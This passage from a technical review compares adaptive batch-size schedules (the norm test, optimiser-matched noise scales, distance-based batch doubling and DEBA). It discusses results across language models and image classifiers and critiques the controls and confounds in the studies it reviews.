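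Taking fewer steps saved little time, because four GPUs processed the same 2 million sequences in every run. The 1.1-billion-weight model trained in 32.8 hours with a threshold of 0.085 and in 34.5 hours with a constant batch of 4,096, although the constant-batch run took 78% more steps.

The local-SGD paper also reports runs on a language model with 300 million weights, at a peak learning rate of 0.001. With 32 steps between synchronisations, an adaptive run that averaged 1,054 sequences per GPU reached a loss of 4.66, while a constant batch of 1,024 reached 4.82. This lead of 0.16 is more believable than one of 1.93, but a loss above 4.6 still suggests that the model had barely trained.

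### A noise scale for each optimiser

The norm test measures the gradient and its noise by their ordinary length, which suits SGD because SGD moves the weights along the gradient itself. Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* that other optimisers need other measures. Their simplest case is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same distance $\eta$, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. Adam reduces to sign descent when its running averages include only the current gradient.

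With an exact gradient, a sign-descent step lowers the loss by about $\eta \sum_i |G_i|$, so progress depends on the sum of the absolute slopes. With a noisy gradient $g = G + e$, the step is $p = \operatorname{sign}(g)$, and

$$G \cdot p = g \cdot p - e \cdot p \ge \sum_i |g_i| - \sum_i |e_i|$$

On average, $\sum_i |g_i|$ is at least $\sum_i |G_i|$, and $\sum_i |e_i|$ is at most $\sum_i \sigma_i/\sqrt{B}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the per-example gradient for weight $i$. The expected progress is therefore at least

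$$\eta \left( \sum_i |G_i| - \frac{1}{\sqrt{B}}\sum_i \sigma_i \right)$$

and the squared ratio of the two sums gives the noise scale for sign descent:

$$N_{\text{sign}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i |G_i|\right)^2}$$

In the earlier example of two weights with a noise variance of 10 each and slopes of 1 and 0.1, the ordinary noise scale is about 20, while $N_{\text{sign}}$ is $40/1.21$, or about 33. The weight with the small slope counts for more in $N_{\text{sign}}$, as it should, because sign descent moves both weights equally far.

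Muon has a similar formula. It treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and moves the weights by about the same amount along each pattern. The sum of the singular values therefore takes the place of the sum of the absolute slopes:

$$N_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{\left(\operatorname{tr} C^{1/2}\right)^2}{\lVert G \rVert_*^2}$$

Here $\lVert G \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of the gradient matrix $G$. The matrix $C$ is the average of $(\nabla\ell - G)(\nabla\ell - G)^\top$ over examples, and $\operatorname{tr} C^{1/2}$ is the sum of the square roots of its eigenvalues. The derivation applies to Muon without momentum, which the paper calls stochastic spectral descent.

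Subtracting a penalty for curvature and choosing the best learning rate, as in McCandlish's derivation, gives the guaranteed share of the progress that an exact gradient would make:

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{N_{\text{sign}}/B}\right)^2$$

The new formula gives a lower limit on progress, which is 25% of the maximum when the batch is 4 times the noise scale and 56% at 16 times. SGD makes 80% of the maximum at 4 times its own noise scale. The limit is loose because it guarantees no progress when the batch is smaller than the noise scale, whereas real runs do make progress there, since each gradient sign is right slightly more often than wrong. Naganuma's team therefore use the formula to track how the batch size should change and tune the overall multiple.

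Their schedule is more cautious than Lau's. They keep the batch size constant while the learning rate warms up over the first 15% of the data. After that they measure the noise every 100 steps, from the differences between GPUs, and smooth the measurements over time. They set the batch size to the noise scale divided by $\theta^2$ whenever that is larger than the current batch size. In the language-model runs $\theta$ was always 0.6, which makes the batch size about 2.8 times the noise scale. The learning rate rises with the square root of the batch size.

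### Ten seeds on 160 million weights

Naganuma's team trained a Llama-type model with 160 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens of C4, using ten random seeds for each setting. The adaptive runs started at 64 sequences per batch, or 256 for sign descent. The table gives average validation losses and the steps saved by the time a run reached the lowest loss of its constant-batch baseline. Signum is sign descent with momentum.

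| Optimiser | Constant 64 | Constant 256 | Adaptive, ordinary noise scale | Adaptive, matching noise scale | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | 4.139 | 3.936 | 3.891 | 3.840 | 23% |
| Signum | 3.374 | 3.446 | 3.384 | 3.371 | 67% |
| AdamW | 3.299 | 3.323 | 3.313 | 3.303 | 67% |
| Spectral descent | 3.749 | 3.940 | 3.744 | 3.729 | 16% |
| Muon | 3.304 | 3.341 | 3.318 | 3.306 | 67% |

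Lau's best constant run with 1.1 billion weights ended at 3.817 on more text from the same collection, well above the 3.323 that AdamW reached here at a constant batch of 256 with a seventh of the weights. (The two teams may have split the text into tokens differently, so the comparison is rough.)

With AdamW, the adaptive schedule ended at a loss of 3.3031, against 3.2991 for the constant batch of 64. The two are effectively tied, because the difference of 0.004 is smaller than the spread between seeds, about 0.005 for each. The adaptive schedule closed 83% of the gap between the two constant batches with AdamW, 95% with Muon and slightly more than 100% with Signum. The average adaptive run with AdamW ended slightly above the baseline's average loss, so the 67% saving applies only to seeds that reached the target.

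The constant batch of 64 takes about 24,400 steps, so a 67% saving leaves about 8,000. If the adaptive runs used all the data in about that many steps, their average batch was roughly 195 sequences. Interpolating between the constant runs at 64 and 256 gives an estimated loss for a matched constant batch of 3.318 with AdamW, 3.334 with Muon and 3.431 with Signum. The adaptive runs were lower by 0.015, 0.027 and 0.060. As with Seesaw, the estimate is probably biased in favour of the growing batch, but this is still some of the better evidence that growing the batch can lower the loss at an equal number of steps.

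The evidence is clearer for sign descent without momentum, though few people train language models that way. Here the team also ran a constant batch of 128. Constant batches of 64, 128 and 256 ended at 4.139, 3.996 and 3.936. An adaptive run that started at 64 ended at 3.682, 0.25 below the best constant batch, after a median of 9,950 steps. That implies an average batch of about 157, near the middle of the range of constant sizes. Sign descent benefits more than the other optimisers because its steps stay the same length however small the gradient gets, and it has no momentum to average out the noise.

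Matching the noise scale to the optimiser lowered the loss by about 0.01 for AdamW, Signum and Muon, and by 0.05 for sign descent. In another test, with sign descent starting from a batch of 64, the matching scale reached a loss of 3.682, while the ordinary scale reached 3.743 with a separately tuned threshold and 9% more steps. With the matching scale, thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 gave losses of 3.691, 3.682 and 3.729 in 7,650, 9,950 and 12,374 steps. All three losses were lower than the ordinary scale's. The number of steps rose with the threshold, as it should, unlike in Lau's smallest model.

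The larger test went less well. Naganuma's team trained a 1-billion-weight model on 22 billion tokens and compared a constant batch of 256 with an adaptive schedule that started at 64. These are average validation losses over ten seeds:

| Optimiser | Constant 256 | Adaptive | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | 3.142 | 2.995 | 32% |
| Signum | 2.831 | 2.835 | 12% |
| AdamW | 2.770 | 2.802 | never reached the baseline's loss |

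AdamW lost by 0.032, and chance doesn't explain it because the spread between seeds was at most 0.005. One reason may be that there was little gap to close. Zhang's formula allows a batch of about 800 sequences on 22 billion tokens, so 256 was well within that limit. Growing the batch from 64 could recover at most the small amount lost by using 256, and a poorly chosen schedule could lose more. The size of the gap is unknown because the team did not train with a constant batch of 64 at this scale.

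Measuring the noise takes little extra time for sign-based optimisers but much more for Muon. With one measurement every 100 steps, measuring the scale for sign descent added 0.2% to the average step time of the smaller model and 0.3% to that of the larger. Measuring the Muon scale added 14% and 40%, because it requires the eigenvalues of a large matrix for every layer. A 67% reduction in steps far outweighs a 14% increase in step time, provided that enough GPUs are available to process the larger batches quickly.

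### Images again, with a matching noise scale

Naganuma and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer on ImageWoof, a subset of ImageNet with ten breeds of dog. They ran five seeds per setting, with a search over learning rates for each optimiser. The adaptive runs started at 128 images per batch. The table gives validation losses:

| Optimiser | Constant 128 | Constant 512 | Adaptive | Steps saved |
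|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 1.197 | 1.454 | 1.185 | 4% |
| SGD | 1.483 | 1.647 | 1.318 | 40% |
| Normalised SGD | 1.198 | 1.561 | 1.329 | never reached the baseline's loss |
| Sign descent | 1.200 | 1.515 | 1.193 | 27% |
| Signum | 1.299 | 1.511 | 1.232 | 11% |
| AdamW | 0.975 | 1.065 | 0.934 | 11% |
| Muon | 0.658 | 0.716 | 0.643 | 58% |

For six of the seven optimisers, the adaptive run did better than constant batches of both 128 and 512. Its batch started at 128 and could only grow, so a constant batch of the same average size would be larger than 128, and the losses at 512 suggest that it would do worse than 128. So growing the batch probably beat a constant batch of the same average size here. However, the adaptive runs got some extra tuning, because the team tried four thresholds for them and the constant runs have no threshold to tune. The leads over the constant batch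 of 128 are also small for momentum SGD, sign descent and Muon, at most 0.015.

The result on CIFAR-10 looks similar at first. A ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs reached at least the accuracy of a constant batch of 256 with five of six optimisers, and needed 22% to 72% fewer steps to get there. But a constant batch of 512 takes half as many steps as one of 256, and it did as well or better with four of the six:

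| Optimiser | Constant 256 (%) | Constant 512 (%) | Adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 93.57 | 93.41 | 93.31 |
| SGD | 92.57 | 92.08 | 93.56 |
| Sign descent | 93.18 | 93.21 | 93.23 |
| Signum | 93.54 | 93.77 | 93.82 |
| AdamW | 93.60 | 93.99 | 93.76 |
| Muon | 94.50 | 94.67 | 94.64 |

With AdamW, the adaptive run saved 22% of the steps and ended 0.23 points behind the constant batch of 512, which saved 50%. Only plain SGD gained much from the adaptive schedule, about a point over the better constant batch. For the other optimisers, the baseline batch of 256 images was too small to show a generalisation gap, and doubling it would have saved half the steps without any measurement of noise.

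## Do growing batches help CIFAR-10 and language models alike?

The best side-by-side test comes from Fazla and colleagues, who in October 2026 applied the same rule for growing the batch to three language models and three image datasets. In the language models, the growing batch reached a lower validation loss than either a small or a large constant batch. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it fitted the training images better than small-batch training did but had a higher test loss.

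### Noise that grows with distance

Most theory of SGD assumes that the variance of the gradient noise has one upper limit that holds wherever the weights are. Fazla's team let the limit rise with the distance $r$ between the current weights and the starting weights:

$$\sigma^2(r) = p + q\,r^a$$

Here $p$ is the variance at the start of training, and $q$ and $a$ set how fast it rises. Setting $a = 0$ gives the usual assumption, and $a = 2$ gives an older model named after Blum and Gladyshev.

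To fit the three numbers, the team moved the weights of untrained networks away from their starting values in random directions and measured the variance of the batch gradients at each new position. They tried 50 distances, with 10 directions for each. The last column follows from their fits.

| Network | Data | Exponent $a$ | Distance at which the variance has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 100 million weights | C4 text | 0.98 | 227 |
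| OLMo2, 600 million weights | C4 text | 1.38 | 428 |
| OLMo2, 1 billion weights | C4 text | 1.49 | 527 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 1.25 | 55 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 1.19 | 62 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.96 | 77 |

All the exponents are well below 2, so the older model overstates the growth. Among the language models, the exponent rises with model size. The doubling distance rises too, but a larger model has more weights to move. Spread evenly over the weights, all three distances come to a change of about 0.02 per weight.

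These measurements are weak evidence about the noise during training, because training moves the weights to places where the loss is low, not in random directions. The gradients there may vary quite differently from one example to the next. Fazla's team used the formula to calculate the variance they plot beside their training curves.

### Doubling the batch as the weights move

To keep the variance of the batch gradient at its initial level, the batch has to grow by a factor of $1 + (q/p)\,r^a$. The rule rounds this factor up to a power of two:

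$$k = 2^{\lceil \log_2 (1 + (q/p)\, r^a) \rceil}$$

The batch is then $k$ times its starting size. The usual scaling rules raise the learning rate, which also follows an ordinary decay schedule.

For the 1-billion-weight model, $p$ is 95.5 and $q$ is 0.00839, so $q/p$ is 0.0000879. At a distance of 1,000 from the start, $r^{1.49}$ is about 29,500 and the factor is $1 + 2.59 = 3.59$. Rounding up gives $k = 4$, so the batch goes from 64 sequences to 256 and the learning rate doubles. The batch doubles again at a distance of about 1,100, and again at about 1,950.

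Because the rule always rounds up, any movement gives $k = 2$. Taken literally, the rule uses the starting batch for one step and then doubles it.

Unlike the norm test, the rule needs no noise measurements during the run, only one set of measurements before training and then the distance travelled. For the 100-million-weight model, the measurements took 50 minutes on one GPU, and training with the growing batch took 17 minutes on four. The total was slightly more GPU time than the small-batch run used, so for a model of that size the method saves GPU time only if someone trains it more than once.

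The theory behind the rule concerns how many examples it takes to bring the gradient below some small size $\varepsilon$. In the worst case that number grows as $\varepsilon^{-(4+a)}$, and SGD with a growing batch achieves this rate. Halving $\varepsilon$ then takes 16 times as many examples when $a = 0$ and 45 times as many when $a = 1.49$. The proof shows that a growing batch is enough to reach this rate, but it doesn't show that a constant one is worse. Fazla and colleagues mention that, for $a = 2$, an earlier paper from the same group gets the same rate from normalised SGD without increasing the batch. Normalised SGD is also closer to Adam than plain SGD is.

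### Three language models

The team trained the three OLMo2 models on 2, 12 and 20 billion tokens, or about 20 tokens per weight. They used AdamW, warmed up the learning rate over the first 5% of training, then decayed it on a cosine schedule to a tenth of its peak. The losses are averages over three seeds, and the average batch size follows from the number of steps and the sequence length of 2,048 tokens.

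| Weights | Run | Batch (sequences) | Steps | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Small | 32 | 30,518 | 3.461 |
| | Large | 512 | 1,908 | 3.514 |
| | Growing | 365 on average | 2,673 | 3.435 |
| 600 million | Small | 32 | 183,106 | 2.919 |
| | Large | 512 | 11,444 | 2.871 |
| | Growing | 395 on average | 14,824 | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | Small | 64 | 152,588 | 2.685 |
| | Large | 2,048 | 4,769 | 2.670 |
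| | Growing | 1,218 on average | 8,015 | 2.633 |

The growing batch beat the better of the two constant batches at every size, by 0.026, 0.023 and 0.037. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.01, so these leads are probably real. The advantage is less clear on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, where the growing batch led the better constant batch by less than 0.2 points at the two smaller sizes and by 0.7 at the largest.

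At 100 million weights, the small batch beat the large one by 0.053 and the growing batch beat it by 0.079, so the growing batch closed 149% of the gap. At 600 million and 1 billion weights, the small batch was the worst of the three runs, so there was no gap to close. The formula for the share closed gives −48% and −247% for these two models, but those figures are meaningless.

Fazla's team read the poor small-batch results as support for their theory. Noise grows faster with distance in larger models, so it should harm small-batch training more late in the run. But the team acknowledge that the larger models also trained on more text, which by itself allows bigger batches. Zhang's team's formula gives a limit of about 260, 610 and 780 sequences for these three amounts of data. A batch of 512 is well over the limit for the smallest model and within it for the middle one, which fits the results.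 But the largest model did better with a batch of 2,048 than with 64, even though 2,048 is more than twice its limit.

The small-batch runs may have been at a disadvantage because all the runs used the same $\beta_2$ of 0.95 for Adam, a setting that Marek's team had found hurts small batches. With 32 sequences per batch, Adam's average of squared gradients covers less than a million tokens, compared with 14 million at 512. Marek's correction would raise $\beta_2$ to about 0.997 at the smaller batch size. The learning rate probably isn't the cause, since it was tuned only at the small batch size.

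The explanation given for why the rule works is also doubtful. For Adam, the noise that reaches the weights is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt{B}$. The rule multiplies the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ whenever it multiplies the batch size by $k$, so the larger step cancels the noise reduction from the larger batch. If noise were all that mattered, the growing-batch run should have matched the small-batch run, but it did better.

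Some of the growing run's lead over the large-batch run may come from its lower learning rate early in training. For the 100-million-weight model, the large-batch run reached a learning rate of 0.016 after about 95 steps, while the growing run started from a base rate of 0.004 and raised it only as the batch grew. Giving the large-batch run a longer warm-up would test this.

### The missing constant batch

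A fair control for the growing runs would be constant batches of about 365, 395 and 1,218 sequences, but the team trained constant batches only at 32 and 512 for the two smaller models and at 64 and 2,048 for the largest. A straight line between each model's two constant runs, plotted against the logarithm of the batch size, gives estimates of 3.507, 2.875 and 2.672 for the missing controls. The growing runs were lower than these estimates by 0.073, 0.027 and 0.039.

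There is probably a dip between the two points, which a straight line through them can't show. Bergsma's team trained a 610-million-weight model, nearly the same size as the middle one, on the same 12 billion tokens. Their best constant batch was 252, which beat 504 by 0.008 and 63 by 0.020. If the OLMo2 runs have a similar dip, a well-chosen constant batch would recover about a third of the growing batch's lead at 600 million weights. The rest could still be a benefit of growth, or of the longer warm-up that growth amounts to.

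Compared with the small batch, the growing batch cut the number of steps by more than 90% but training time by only about 40%, 28% and 20%. Compared with the large batch, it took 30% to 68% more steps and 3% to 7% more time.

### Three sets of photographs

For images, the team trained a ResNet-50 using SGD with momentum, for 200 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 90 on ImageNet. They scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and decayed it to zero on a cosine schedule.

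| Data | Run | Batch | Steps | Final training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 64 | 156,200 | 0.000262 | Lowest |
| | Large | 512 | 19,400 | 0.000204 | Highest |
| | Growing | 420 on average | 23,800 | 0.000200 | Between |
| CIFAR-100 | Small | 64 | 156,200 | 0.00222 | Lowest |
| | Large | 512 | 19,400 | 0.00150 | Highest |
| | Growing | 427 on average | 23,440 | 0.00175 | Between |
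| ImageNet | Small | 128 | 900,810 | Highest | 0.926 |
| | Large | 1,024 | 112,590 | Lowest | 0.914 |
| | Growing | 907 on average | 127,100 | Between | 0.926 |

On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the small batch had the highest training loss and the lowest test loss. The growing batch took about 15% as many steps as the small batch and had a lower test loss than the large batch, so it closed part of the gap. A better fit to the training set doesn't explain this improvement, because the growing batch's training loss was higher than the large batch's on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 the two differed by less than the spread between seeds.

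On ImageNet the large constant batch had the best test loss. The growing batch took 13% more steps and ended with the same test loss as the small one.

As with the language models, no run used a constant batch size equal to the growing batch's average. That average was 420, close to the large batch size of 512, so such a run would probably have done about as well as the large-batch run on CIFAR-10, perhaps slightly better. The comparison also uses test loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so it doesn't show which network labelled more images correctly.

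### Is reused data the reason?

Fazla and colleagues explain the contrast by how many times the model trains on the same data. In single-pass training, lowering the training loss also lowers the validation loss. On CIFAR, the first pass is only 0.5% of training, and the networks have almost memorised the images by the end. The team think the regularising effect of small batches then matters more than any gain in optimisation. They place ImageNet in between because it is large enough to keep training and test loss close together. On ImageNet, runs with lower training loss also have lower test loss.

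Their experiments don't isolate data reuse as the cause, because the language and image runs also differ in network type, optimiser, scaling rule and final learning rate. The team did not train a language model on repeated text or an image classifier on fresh images.

Vyas and colleagues found that small batches did better only when the data repeated, and Min found the same pattern as on CIFAR-10 in a language model trained on a repeated pool of text. Neither tried a growing batch on repeated data, so nobody has directly tested whether the benefit of growing the batch in language models disappears when the text repeats.

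The difference between language models and CIFAR classifiers would probably fade gradually as the text is repeated. Earlier work had found that repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text for about four passes, and Min found that this number depends on the batch size. With larger batches, training on repeated text stays close to training on fresh text for more passes but fewer steps. A language model trained for two or three passes should therefore still behave more like a single-pass run than like a CIFAR classifier.

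The noise part of the explanation has two problems. The first is that the linear rule gave both constant-batch CIFAR runs the same peak ratio of learning rate to batch size, and the growing-batch run kept that ratio as its batch grew. If the regularising effect depended on that ratio alone, as in the simple theory, the three runs should have generalised equally well.

The other is batch normalisation. The team trained on four GPUs, and unless the GPUs pooled their statistics, each one normalised 16 images at a time in the small-batch run and 128 in the large-batch run. The estimated mean of a signal typically varies by about 25% of the signal's standard deviation with 16 images and by 9% with 128. Hoffer's results showed that restoring this kind of noise can recover part of the lost accuracy. The OLMo2 models don't use batch normalisation, so it may account for some of the difference between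 images and text.

### One rule on six image networks

CIFAR-10 results also depend on the network. Belias, Ezzati-Jivan and Khomh (2025), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tested an adaptive rule called DEBA on six image networks with five seeds each. After each epoch, DEBA measures the variance of the gradient, the change in its length and the change in the loss. It multiplies the batch size by 1.5 if the variance is low compared with the last 15 epochs and the other two measures are steady. If the variance is high or the gradient's length jumps, it cuts the batch size by a fifth. After any change, it waits ten epochs before making another.

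DEBA computes its variance across the entries of a single gradient, not across examples. Because the entries average about zero, this variance is close to the squared length of the gradient divided by the number of weights. The rule therefore responds to the size of the gradient and does not directly measure its noise.

Belias and colleagues set two thresholds for each network, using a full training run at a constant batch of 64. They also tried one pair of thresholds for all six networks. These are the CIFAR-10 results after 100 epochs, compared with the constant batch of 64. A negative time saving means DEBA was slower.

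| Network | Accuracy at constant 64 (%) | Change, own thresholds (points) | Time saved (%) | Change, shared thresholds (points) | Time saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3 | 69.5 | +7.0 | 50 | +7.0 | 38 |
| ResNet-18 | 83.1 | +2.4 | 37 | −0.2 | −11 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 83.2 | +2.4 | 48 | −1.0 | −26 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.0 | +1.4 | 55 | −0.3 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.1 | −0.6 | 43 | +0.4 | −6 |
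| ViT-B16 (vision transformer) | 68.8 | −0.6 | 8 | 0.0 | −2 |

When each network had its own thresholds, DEBA made the smallest one 7 points more accurate in half the time but did not usefully improve the vision transformer's accuracy. When the networks shared thresholds, only MobileNet-V3 benefited much. The shared rule shrinks the batch whenever the gradient variance exceeds half its recent median, as it does in a typical epoch, which probably explains why most networks trained no faster than with a constant batch.

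The waiting time between batch size changes mattered just as much. When Belias and colleagues cut it from ten epochs to two, ResNet-50 ended 12.6 points behind its constant-batch run, and four other networks also ended behind theirs. The researchers attribute this to batch normalisation and momentum, which need several epochs to settle after each change.

The gains in accuracy are weak evidence for growing the batch, because every run kept the learning rate at 0.01. The noise therefore persists with a constant batch, while growing the batch reduces it, much as ordinary learning-rate decay would. The baselines were also poor. The ResNet-18 reached 83%, whereas Geiping's team got 95.7% from a ResNet-18 with small-batch SGD, though with three times as many epochs. Nor was DEBA compared with a constant batch of similar average size. A run that raised its batch at every opportunity would average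 a little over 200 images, and on these networks a constant batch of 200 at the same learning rate would be faster and less noisy than one of 64.

Belias and colleagues also propose a stability score, calculated from the constant-batch run, to predict which networks will benefit. Networks that score between 0.45 and 0.55 should gain consistently, but the vision transformer scored 0.546 and gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10. The team studied only six networks and chose the band after seeing the results, so the score needs testing on new networks. ResNet-50, the network in Fazla's image experiments, had the lowest score of the six, and its change in accuracy ranged from about −4 to +2 points depending on the random seed.
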